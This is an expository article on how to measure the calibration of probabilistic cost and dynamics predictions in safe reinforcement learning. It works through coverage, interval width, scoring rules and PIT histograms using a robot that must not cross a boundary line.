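# Measuring the calibration of probabilistic cost and dynamics predictions

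## What cost and dynamics models predict, and what calibration means

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she predicted an 80% chance of rain. The same standard applies to machines that predict the results of their own actions and use those predictions to choose what to do next. If a robot's model predicts a 1% chance of collision when the real chance is 10%, the robot will take actions that it would have rejected with a correct prediction.

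### An agent with a limit on cost

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, and limits it. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, formulates the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The agent looks for the policy (its rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward while keeping expected cost within the limits. Because cost is separate from reward, a large reward cannot make up for exceeding a limit.

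The agent needs a prediction to judge an action before taking it. A dynamics model takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a probability distribution over the next state. A cost model takes the same inputs and returns a distribution over cost. Both outputs are usually called predictive distributions, because they give a full distribution instead of a single best guess. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the two models into one "world model" that predicts next state, reward and cost together, and warn that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

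If cost is a known function of the state, the agent can get the cost distribution from the dynamics model by converting each possible next state into its cost. Otherwise, it has to learn the distribution from experience. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) does this with several networks, each of which outputs quantiles of the distribution of total future cost. The paper's reason for learning the whole distribution is that costs are sparse, so most steps have zero cost and the important information is in the tail.

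An experiment on a real vehicle suggests that the spread of a prediction can matter. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle made of tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. The cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions. Their method makes the policy stay within the cost limit under every model in a set of learned models. A comparison version applied the limit only to the average of the models' cost estimates, and it had higher costs during training. The hardware test had only three runs, but the simulations support its result. In them, the average-only version broke the limit on two standard control tasks, a pendulum and a cart-pole.

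### Distributions, quantiles and intervals

Take a wheeled robot that must not cross a boundary line on the floor. Its cost at each time step is the overshoot, the distance in centimetres by which its front edge is past the line when the step ends. An overshoot of −10 means that the robot is 10 cm short of the line, and the limit is 0. (Benchmarks usually record a cost of zero for as long as the robot stays inside. Keeping the minus sign changes none of the decisions below, and it leaves something to predict on the many steps that end well short of the line.)

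Similar robots appear in the literature. In the *Circle* task from Ji and colleagues' benchmark, a robot earns reward by driving fast around a circle and incurs cost when it leaves the permitted area. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) still uses that task, with a simulated car that has two driven wheels and a free-turning rear wheel.

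If Y is the overshoot that will follow a particular action, the cumulative distribution function, F(y), is the predicted probability that Y will be at most y. The p quantile, F⁻¹(p), is the smallest value at which F reaches p, so the overshoot should be at or below the 95% quantile with 95% probability. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles, and its nominal level is the probability that the model assigns to that range. The central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The upper end of the central 95% interval is the 97.5% quantile, not the 95% quantile.

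Many dynamics models output a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution because two numbers determine it: the mean μ, which is its centre, and the standard deviation σ, which measures its spread. Each quantile equals μ plus a fixed multiple of σ, and for the 95% quantile that multiple is 1.645. If the model predicts an overshoot with mean −10 cm and standard deviation 4 cm, the 95% quantile is −10 + 1.645 × 4, or about −3.4 cm, and the central 90% interval runs from about −16.6 to −3.4 cm.

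Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe how a neural network learns to output these two numbers. For a single variable with observed value y, training minimises the sum, over all recorded transitions, of

(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

A small σ makes the first term large when the mean is off, while a large σ makes the second term large regardless of the error. With μ fixed, the best constant σ² is the average squared error on the training data. In practice, training with this loss doesn't reliably produce correct uncertainty. Chua and colleagues note that the network's variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike those it trained on, and *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports that models trained with this loss are prone to overconfidence or underconfidence.

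A common remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Chua and colleagues trained five, each on its own random resample of the data, and averaged their predictive distributions. This gives a different result from averaging their quantiles. Suppose two networks both predict a standard deviation of 4 cm, but one predicts a mean overshoot of −14 cm and the other −6 cm. Their 95% quantiles average −3.4 cm, the same as the 95% quantile of a single network with a mean of −10 cm and the same standard deviation. The 95% quantile of the averaged distribution is about −0.9 cm, much closer to the line, because the difference between the two means widens the combined forecast.

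Uncertainty in a forecast comes partly from noise in the world and partly from the model's lack of knowledge, and observed outcomes test only their combined effect. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from X-rays whether patients need a cast. If half of the patients given a 50% forecast need one, the forecast is calibrated, whether each X-ray was truly ambiguous or the model could not tell clear cases apart.

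### The constraint-checking rule

The agent can use its predictive distribution to test each candidate action, accepting it if the predicted 95% quantile of cost is at or below the limit. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) use a quantile in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* because, by definition, the 95% quantile of cost is at most the limit exactly when the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 5%. They apply this condition to the total cost of a whole run, while the robot applies it to the overshoot at the next step.

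A limit on expected cost gives no such control. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can take either of two paths to its goal. The first path has a lower average cost but a longer tail of bad outcomes, so its total cost is more likely to exceed 10. An agent that compares averages picks the first path, which is the wrong choice if a cost above 10 stands for a catastrophe.

Both kinds of limit are in current use. Vignola and colleagues set a limit on expected cost for their race car. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) argue that many requirements in robotics are limits on a probability, such as the chance of hitting an obstacle at any point in an episode. They extend a training method to cover such limits and test it on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

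For a Gaussian forecast, the rule is to accept the action if μ + 1.645σ is at or below the limit. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) uses this form to keep the predicted mean away from a boundary by a margin proportional to the predicted standard deviation. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026) does the same, and adds that switching to a stricter measure, conditional value at risk (the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases), changes only the multiple of σ. For the worst 5%, the multiple is about 2.06 instead of 1.645.

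So σ alone can determine the decision. With a mean of −10 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm, the 95% quantile is −3.4 cm and the robot accepts the action. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the 95% quantile is +1.5 cm and the robot refuses. Suppose the model predicts a standard deviation of 4 cm when the true value is 7 cm. The robot accepts the action based on a predicted crossing probability of 0.6%, but the real probability is 7.7%, above the rule's 5% limit. Because the predicted mean is correct, a measure of average prediction error would miss this fault.

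There is some evidence that calibration matters for real planners. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* compared models that forecast movement by how well a planner performed with each. The planner succeeded more often when the stated confidence levels were closer to correct, and a smaller position error did not necessarily lead to better plans. In some comparisons, though, modest improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference to planning.

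### Calibration and sharpness

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, give the definition that most work on dynamics models has adopted in some form. A model is calibrated if, for every probability p between 0 and 1,

P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p

where F is the model's forecast for the input at hand, and the probability on the left runs over inputs and outcomes together. In plain terms, 95% of outcomes should land at or below their predicted 95% quantiles, 50% at or below their medians, and so on. It follows that a 90% prediction interval should contain about 90% of outcomes. If only 80 outcomes in 100 fall below their 95% quantiles, the model is miscalibrated at that level.

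*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) applies the definition of calibration to dynamics models, with the next state as the outcome. It also gives a version for discrete states, in which about 80% of the transitions to which the model assigns a probability of 0.8 should occur.

Neural networks often fail to meet this standard. Kuleshov and colleagues found that a 90% interval from a standard Bayesian method generally does not contain the true outcome 90% of the time. *World Models* (2026), a survey, still lists calibration as a difficulty for deep networks.

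The definition concerns an average over all the inputs in the data, which is a weaker demand than being right for each input separately. (Theorems about safe learning use "well-calibrated" in another sense again: with high probability, the true dynamics lie inside the model's confidence bounds at every state and action at once.)

A model can also be calibrated but uninformative about individual cases. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives an example with two forecasters. In each round, a number m is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and then the outcome is drawn from a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees m and predicts the second Gaussian. The "climatological" forecaster ignores m and always predicts a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of outcomes over many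 rounds. Both are calibrated, and the standard graphical check for calibration did not distinguish between them in the paper's simulation of 10,000 rounds.

Let m stand for everything that the state and the action reveal about cost. If an agent applies the constraint-checking rule to the climatological forecast, the predicted 95% quantile is 2.33 in every round. The agent therefore accepts every action if the limit is 3 and refuses every action if the limit is 2, so it cannot distinguish braking from accelerating.

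The climatological forecaster lacks sharpness, the narrowness of the predictive distributions. Its central 90% interval is 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The condition is essential because anyone can produce narrow intervals by ignoring what happens.

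Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters much more than sharpness for an agent that plans with a model. That seems right for an agent under a safety limit, because a forecast that is too narrow lets dangerous actions through, while one that is too wide mostly reduces reward. But some sharpness is still needed, since a forecaster who always predicts the climatological average can be calibrated and still be no help to a robot choosing between actions.

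### The robot's test set

To measure calibration, the robot's engineers need transitions that were not used to train the model. Suppose they have 10,000. Each transition records a starting state (position, heading and speed), the action the robot took, and the state one time step later, which determines the overshoot. For each transition, the engineers give the model the starting state and action, save its predictive distribution, and pair it with the actual overshoot. That overshoot is a single draw from the true distribution, which the engineers cannot observe.

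Of the 10,000 transitions, 100 start within braking distance of the boundary, meaning the distance the robot needs to stop from its top speed. These 100 start in near-constraint states, where a violation within a few steps is a real possibility. The outcome depends on the robot's speed, heading and action, since it can still stop if it is moving slowly enough. In the other 9,900 transitions, the robot starts with room to stop at any speed. This imbalance is expected for a robot that mostly keeps its distance from the boundary.

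If the model is calibrated over the whole test set, about 500 of the 10,000 overshoots should exceed their predicted 95% quantiles. If those 500 were spread evenly, about five would fall among the 100.

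## Interval coverage, interval width and scoring rules

The most direct check on a prediction interval is to count how often it contains the outcome. For each of the 10,000 test transitions, the engineers look up the model's interval, with lower end l and upper end u, and see whether the overshoot y landed inside it. The empirical coverage is the fraction that did:

C = (number of transitions with l ≤ y ≤ u) / n

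where n is the number of transitions. Many papers call it the prediction interval coverage probability, or PICP. How close it should come to the nominal level depends on n.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely have a measured coverage of exactly 90%, because each outcome is a random draw. If hits and misses are independent and the true coverage is p, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) over n transitions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% coverage, this is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 transitions and 3 points for 100. A coverage of 88% on the full test set is therefore more than six standard errors below 90%, so the model is almost certainly miscalibrated. A coverage of 88% on the 100 near-constraint transitions is within one standard error of 90%, which is consistent with good calibration.

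*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) uses this error to set a pass mark at the nominal level minus 1.645 standard errors. For 90% intervals, the pass mark is 89.5% with 10,000 transitions and 85.1% with 100. This makes engineers less likely to reject a good model because of bad luck on a small test set. But the test is most lenient where data are scarcest, which for the robot is near the boundary. With 100 transitions, a model with a true coverage of 86% passes more often than not.

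The engineers could instead require observed coverage at least 1.645 standard errors above 90%. That takes at least 95 hits out of 100, and a model with a true coverage of exactly 90% would pass only about 6% of the time. With 100 transitions, neither rule separates sound models from mediocre ones well.

### Transitions from the same episode

The standard error formula assumes that misses are independent, but robot data come in episodes in which each transition starts where the last one ended. If the floor is wet and the model cannot detect this, the robot may slide further than predicted many times in a row.

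Misses can be independent even when the states are correlated. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, considers weather forecasts that match the true distribution given everything known when they are issued, including all earlier outcomes. For one-step-ahead forecasts of this kind, the outcomes' positions within their predictive distributions are independent, however strongly the weather is correlated. For forecasts L steps ahead, positions fewer than L steps apart can be dependent. For example, two successive five-step forecasts share four steps of noise.

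So the simple formula is right for an ideal one-step model. A learned model is seldom ideal, and one that ignores wet floors can have the right coverage on average while its misses arrive in clusters. A common correction replaces n with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the hit-or-miss record at one step and at the next. If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 transitions carry as much information about coverage as 3,333 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 points. For 100 transitions it rises from 3 to 5.2 points.

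The correction can be small. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the word-by-word uncertainty of language models and finds that a correlation of 0.061 reduces the effective sample size by only 11%. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of 35-day weather forecasts started six days apart, and less than 0.01 for forecasts of up to 15 days. A robot's consecutive steps are much closer together in time than these forecasts, so its engineers should measure ρ before assuming it is negligible.

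The formula also assumes that dependence fades steadily from step to step, which isn't true when a wet floor lasts a whole episode. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), which studies conversations with language models, simulated strongly dependent series and found that corrections of this kind could still leave a false-positive rate as high as 52%. The paper combines these corrections with resampling of whole clusters. For the robot, that means drawing whole episodes at random with replacement, recomputing the coverage, repeating this many times, and using the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. If the 100 near-constraint transitions come from only eight approaches to the boundary, there are just eight units to resample, and no correction can make up for having so few.

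### Coverage on the dangerous side

A two-sided interval treats misses above and below it alike. An overshoot below the lower end is harmless because the robot stopped further from the line than predicted, but one above the upper end may be a violation. The constraint-checking rule uses only the upper end, which is the predicted 95% quantile.

*Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Cui, Hu and Zhu, 2020) gives a two-sided definition of calibration alongside the one-sided definition given earlier. The two-sided definition requires the fraction of outcomes between their predicted p₁ and p₂ quantiles to approach p₂ − p₁ as the test set grows. If 5% of outcomes fall below their predicted 5% quantiles and 95% fall below their predicted 95% quantiles, then 90% fall between the two. But the central 90% interval can also have the right coverage when both quantiles are wrong,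 because errors at the two ends can cancel.

Suppose the model predicts a mean overshoot of −10 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm, while the true values are −8.2 cm and 3.6 cm, and it makes the same error at every transition. The central 90% interval runs from −16.6 to −3.4 cm. About 1.0% of outcomes fall below it and 9.2% above it. The two-sided coverage is 89.8%, which is within one standard error of 90% even with 10,000 independent transitions. The central 50% interval also looks almost right, with 49% coverage.

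The one-sided coverage of the 95% quantile is 90.8%, with a standard error of 0.2 points, so the shortfall is clear once the engineers count the upper misses separately. When the predicted 95% quantile is exactly at the limit, the rule accepts an action that has a 9.2% chance of exceeding it, nearly twice the 5% the rule allows.

### Interval width

Any model can reach high coverage with wide enough intervals, so coverage needs a second measure alongside it, usually the mean interval width (the average of u − l over the test set). In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's much wider ones covered 90.7%, so coverage alone could not distinguish the two.

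Under the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, one first discards the models whose coverage is wrong, then chooses the one with the narrowest intervals from the rest. For a one-sided limit, the average value of the upper quantile replaces interval width. Among models whose 95% quantiles have the right coverage, those with lower quantiles let the robot accept more actions.

The mean width does not show how much the widths vary between inputs. A robot that cruises in open space and brakes near a boundary should have intervals of different widths in each case, and Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots of the widths for this reason. Schweizer and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the widths by their mean. A ratio near zero means that the model gives nearly the same width to every input.

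Papers that compare data sets often divide the mean interval width by the range of the outcomes. That range depends only on the transitions with the lowest and highest outcomes, so one violent collision in the test set can make every model's intervals look narrow.

### The coverage width-based criterion

It is tempting to combine coverage and width into one number. The coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Abbas Khosravi and co-authors introduced for neural networks, does this as follows. Let W be the mean width divided by the range, C the empirical coverage and λ the nominal level. Then

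CWC = W if C ≥ λ

CWC = W × (1 + e^(−η(C − λ))) if C < λ

Lower values are better. The parameter η sets how fast the penalty grows as coverage falls, and nothing in the problem determines its value. Khosravi and co-authors proposed η = 50.

The choice of η can decide which model scores better. For example, at a nominal level of 90%, one model might have 85% coverage and a normalised width of 0.1, and another 90% coverage and a width of 0.4. With η = 50, the narrow model has a CWC of 1.32, which is worse than the wide model's 0.4. With η = 10, the narrow model's CWC is 0.26, which is better. The score also doubles as soon as coverage drops below 90%, even though chance alone can cause a drop that small.

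A worse problem is that a forecaster can improve the CWC by issuing useless intervals. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, give an example in which the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and is usually near one of the two ends. The correct central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its width and its CWC are both 0.966. A forecaster could instead announce the whole range from 0 to 1 in a random 90% of cases and the single point 0.5 in the rest. These intervals carry no information, but they contain the outcome 90% of the time and have an average width of only 0.9, so they get a better CWC.

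*Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) gives another case in which the CWC favours a much wider interval over a narrow one with similar coverage, and proposes a revised formula. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) still uses the original CWC as its primary metric, with η = 50. The CWC also did well in a benchmark of deliberately miscalibrated forecasts in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026). However, it is easier for a score to detect deliberately introduced faults than to remain reliable when developers tune their models to it, as they do in practice.

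### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if stating the true distribution gives the best expected score, so the trick with random intervals cannot give a better one. For all the rules below, lower scores are better.

The interval score applies to a central interval with nominal level 1 − α:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l

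IS = (u − l) if l ≤ y ≤ u

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so 2/α is 20. Each extra centimetre of width adds 1 to the score, and each centimetre by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20.

Two forecasts of the robot's overshoot both have a mean of −10 cm. The narrow forecast has a standard deviation of 4 cm and a 90% interval from −16.6 to −3.4 cm. The wide forecast has a standard deviation of 7 cm and a 90% interval from −21.5 to +1.5 cm. If the overshoot is −8 cm, both intervals contain it, and the scores are the interval widths, 13.2 and 23.0. If the robot crosses the line by 2 cm, the narrow interval misses by 5.42 cm and scores 13.2 + 108.4 = 121.6, while the wide interval misses by about 0.5 cm and scores 32.7.

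The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole predictive distribution F instead of one interval:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

The term 1{z ≥ y} is 0 when z is below the outcome y and 1 otherwise. F would equal this step function if the forecaster had known the outcome. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Gneiting and colleagues also write it as E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. This form is convenient for models that produce samples.

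For a Gaussian forecast with z = (y − μ)/σ, the CRPS is σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. (The preprint by Wibbeke and colleagues prints this expression with the opposite sign, which would make every score negative.)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL), or logarithmic score, is −log f(y), where f is the predictive density. For a Gaussian forecast this is

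NLL = (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

which is half of the training loss given earlier, plus a constant. Its value depends on the unit of measurement, so it means little except in comparison with another model's NLL on the same data. It also grows with the square of the error, and a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

The table gives all three scores for the narrow and wide forecasts. The last two rows are long-run averages, assuming the true distribution is Gaussian with a mean of −10 cm.

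| Case | Interval score: narrow | Interval score: wide | CRPS: narrow | CRPS: wide | NLL: narrow | NLL: wide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overshoot is −8 cm | 13.2 | 23.0 | 1.33 | 1.86 | 2.43 | 2.91 |
| Overshoot is +2 cm | 121.6 | 32.7 | 9.75 | 8.30 | 6.81 | 4.33 |
| Average, true standard deviation 4 cm | 16.5 | 23.1 | 2.26 | 2.48 | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Average, true standard deviation 7 cm | 39.3 | 28.9 | 4.18 | 3.95 | 3.84 | 3.36 |

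Whichever forecast is true wins on average under every rule, as it must. The margins are very different, however. When the true standard deviation is 7 cm, the overconfident forecast is 36% worse on the interval score but only 6% worse on the CRPS. This is the same fault that led the robot to accept an unsafe action in the earlier example. An engineer who looked only at the CRPS might dismiss it as a minor difference. (No proper score, in fact, can be relied on to reveal a wrong extreme tail.)

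The interval score penalises misses on the two sides equally, which doesn't suit a cost limit. The pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a predicted quantile q at level τ and an outcome y, it is τ(y − q) if y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below. Sluijterman, Kreuwel and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss*, point out that at high levels an estimate that is too low is penalised more than one that is too high. At the 95% level, each centimetre of underestimation is penalised 19 times as much as a centimetre of overestimation. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses of the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/α, so an engineer can keep only the loss for the upper end.

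Schweizer and colleagues instead multiply the penalty for misses by an extra factor when coverage falls below their pass mark. With 10,000 transitions and a coverage of 80%, the factor is about 2.6. But the penalty again depends on an arbitrary parameter, the factor's growth rate.

### Why a better score need not mean better calibration

A proper score measures more than calibration. The clearest case is the Brier score, which applies to a yes-or-no event such as crossing the line. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same predicted probability. The score then splits exactly into three terms:

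score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency in each group. It is zero for a calibrated model, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. It is large when the model separates risky actions from safe ones. Uncertainty is the variance of the event, which is the same for every model on a given test set. The CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds, so it also mixes calibration with resolution.

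A gain in resolution can therefore outweigh a loss in reliability. Suppose half of the candidate actions never cross the line and half cross it 12% of the time, for an overall rate of 6%. Model A predicts 6% for every action. It is calibrated but has no resolution. Its Brier score is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Model B predicts 0% for the safe half and 4% for the risky half. Its reliability term is 0.0032 and its resolution is 0.0036, so its score is 0.0560, slightly better than A's.

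With a 5% limit on the probability of crossing, model A is useless because a robot using it refuses every action. A robot using model B accepts every action, including those with a 12% chance of a violation, so B is too dangerous to use without recalibration. B still deserves its higher ranking under the score because it contains more information, and recalibration could make it an excellent model.

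The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues has a similar reversal. One of its forecasters, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, knows the current state but distorts every forecast by randomly shifting it up, shifting it down or making it too wide. This forecaster is very slightly miscalibrated but has an average CRPS of 0.61, compared with 0.78 for the calibrated climatological forecaster.

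In models of physical systems, the method with the best interval score can also have worse coverage than another method. *UQ-SHRED* (Gao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that reconstruct pressure and temperature in a simulated rocket-type engine from 16 sensors. On a test run close to the training data, an ensemble of ten networks had the best interval score for 95% intervals, 0.74, but its coverage differed from the nominal level by an average of 13.4 percentage points over five levels. For a method that takes a single prediction and adds a margin learned from held-out data, the average difference was 3.6 points, but the interval score was worse, at 2.17.

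Most of the ensemble's calibration error came from the middle of the distribution, where its 50% intervals contained 85% of outcomes. At the 95% level, the two methods had similar coverage, 97.4% and 96.5%. The ensemble's intervals were too wide, so the better score did not hide overconfidence in this case, although Model B shows that a better score can.

Engineers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the reliability term separately. On a finite test set this term is above zero even for a calibrated model, because observed frequencies fluctuate, so engineers need a baseline to compare it with. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes a suitable test, in which they simulate many datasets on the assumption that the forecasts are calibrated, compute the score components on each, and check whether the real value is unusual compared with the simulated ones. The basic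 version of this test assumes independent data, so the robot's engineers would again have to account for dependence within episodes.

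## Quantile calibration curves and what they miss

A model can have the right coverage at one level but not at another. Gneiting and colleagues tested a standard time-series model on 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. Its 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%. Checking only the 90% level would have missed this fault. A quantile calibration curve compares predicted and observed frequencies at many levels.

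### Building the curve

The robot's engineers first work out where each outcome landed within its own predictive distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is

u = F(y)

which is the probability that the model assigned to an outcome of y or less. Suppose the model predicts a mean overshoot of −10 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm. An overshoot of −8 cm is half a standard deviation above the mean, so its PIT value is 0.69. An overshoot of +2 cm is three standard deviations above the mean, so its PIT value is 0.999.

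An outcome is at or below its predicted p quantile exactly when its PIT value is at or below p. If the model is calibrated, 10% of PIT values are therefore at most 0.1, 20% are at most 0.2, and so on, which means the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1.

To plot this comparison, Kuleshov and colleagues choose m levels, p₁ to pₘ, and compute for each one

p̂ⱼ = (number of transitions with u ≤ pⱼ) / n

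The calibration curve is the plot of p̂ⱼ against pⱼ, and for a calibrated model it follows the diagonal. The calibration score adds up the squared gaps:

cal = Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

Zero is the best score. The weights wⱼ are optional, and Kuleshov and colleagues set them all to 1 in their experiments.

The method needs an adjustment if many outcomes have the same value. Suppose the engineers recorded a cost of zero whenever the robot stayed inside the line, and the model gave a 90% chance of zero cost at every step. Every safe step would then have a PIT value of 0.9, so the values could not be uniform even for a perfect model. The usual remedy is to draw the PIT value at random from the range that F jumps across at the outcome (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026, *Hierarchies of Calibration*). For a safe step, that range is 0 to 0.9.

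The adjustment makes the test valid but not very informative about sparse costs. If the model gives zero cost a 99% chance, the curve below the 99% level measures only how often the cost is zero. Only the top hundredth of the curve reflects the size of the other costs. The signed overshoot avoids this problem.

### An overconfident model

Suppose the model always predicts the right mean and a standard deviation of 4 cm, but the true standard deviation is 8 cm. Each predicted quantile is then half as far from the mean as it should be, so the observed frequency at level p is Φ(½Φ⁻¹(p)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

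| Predicted level | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed frequency | 20.5% | 26.1% | 36.8% | 50.0% | 63.2% | 73.9% | 79.5% |

The central 90% interval covers 79.5% − 20.5%, or 59%, of outcomes. The curve is above the diagonal on the left, crosses it in the middle because the median is correct, and is below it on the right. When the predicted 95% quantile is at the limit, the robot accepts an action with a 20.5% chance of exceeding the limit, about four times the 5% its rule allows.

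This model's calibration score is 0.11 with nine levels from 10% to 90%, but about 1.3 with 99 levels from 1% to 99%, because the score sums the squared gaps over all levels. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same levels. Wibbeke and colleagues describe a normalised version, the square root of the mean squared gap, which is about 0.11 in both cases.

The score also depends on which levels it includes. If it uses nine levels up to 90%, a model that is correct at all of them scores zero even if its 95% quantile covers only 91% of outcomes. If a robot's rule uses the 95% quantile, the engineers should include that level and check its gap separately, since the gap can be hard to detect in a sum over all levels.

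### Reading a PIT histogram

A histogram of the PIT values contains the same information as the curve and shows small departures from uniformity more clearly. Gneiting and colleagues recommend 10 or 20 bins. With 20 bins, the share of values in the middle 18 is the coverage of the central 90% interval.

If the predictive distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, too many outcomes fall near the middle and the histogram has a hump. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) illustrates both shapes using Gaussian forecasts with half and double the true spread.

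A slope in the PIT histogram indicates bias. If the robot usually travels further than predicted, its PIT values are mostly high and the histogram rises to the right. For a cost, this is the dangerous direction because the predicted upper quantiles are too low. Researchers still read the histograms this way. *Homogeneous Stellar Parameters from Heterogeneous Spectra with Deep Learning* (2026), for example, uses them to check a neural network's predictions about stars.

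These readings can be wrong. In one of Gneiting and colleagues' examples, a forecaster always states the correct standard deviation, 1, but gives a mean that is too high by 1 in a random half of cases and too low by 1 in the rest. The histogram is U-shaped, and the 90% intervals cover only 74% of outcomes. An engineer might conclude that the model's noise estimate is too low, when the error is in its means.

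### Four flat histograms

Different faults can also cancel and leave the histogram flat. Gneiting and colleagues showed this in a simulation where all four forecasters produced flat histograms. In the table, N(a, b) is a Gaussian with mean a and variance b, and the true distribution in each round is N(m, 1).

| Forecaster | Predictive distribution | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width of 90% intervals | CRPS |
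| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | N(m, 1) | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of N(m, 1) and either N(m + 1, 1) or N(m − 1, 1), chosen at random | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | N(m + ½, 1), N(m − ½, 1) or N(m, 1.69), chosen at random | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

Only one of the four is ideal, but all four PIT histograms looked essentially flat.

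For Hamill's forecaster, the upward and downward shifts together would produce a U-shaped histogram, and the excess width would produce a hump. The two effects almost cancel, so the observed frequency never differs from the predicted level by more than 0.0032.

The cancellation is of little use to someone relying on a single forecast. The 95% quantile covers 98.4% of outcomes when the forecast is too high or too wide, and 87.4% when it is too low. The average across the three cases is 94.7%, close to the correct 95%. But a third of the forecasts are too low, and if the outcome is a cost, it exceeds their 95% quantile 12.6% of the time, more than twice as often as it should.

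The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel exactly. Its 95% quantile covers 99% of outcomes when the added component is too high and 91% when it is too low, which averages to 95%.

The climatological forecaster's failure is the most relevant to safety because its errors depend on the state rather than on a coin toss. Its 95% quantile is always 2.33. When m is 2, the outcome exceeds that quantile 37% of the time. Only about 2% of rounds have an m of 2 or more, and the many rounds with low m offset them, so the average exceedance rate is still 5%.

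### Probabilistic, exceedance and marginal calibration

Gneiting and colleagues distinguish three properties that a sequence of forecasts can have. Let Fₜ be the forecast in round t and Gₜ the true distribution, and take averages over a growing number of rounds.

- **Probabilistic calibration:** the average of Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(p)) tends to p for every level p. The true probability of landing at or below the predicted p quantile is p on average. This is essentially the same as having uniform PIT values.
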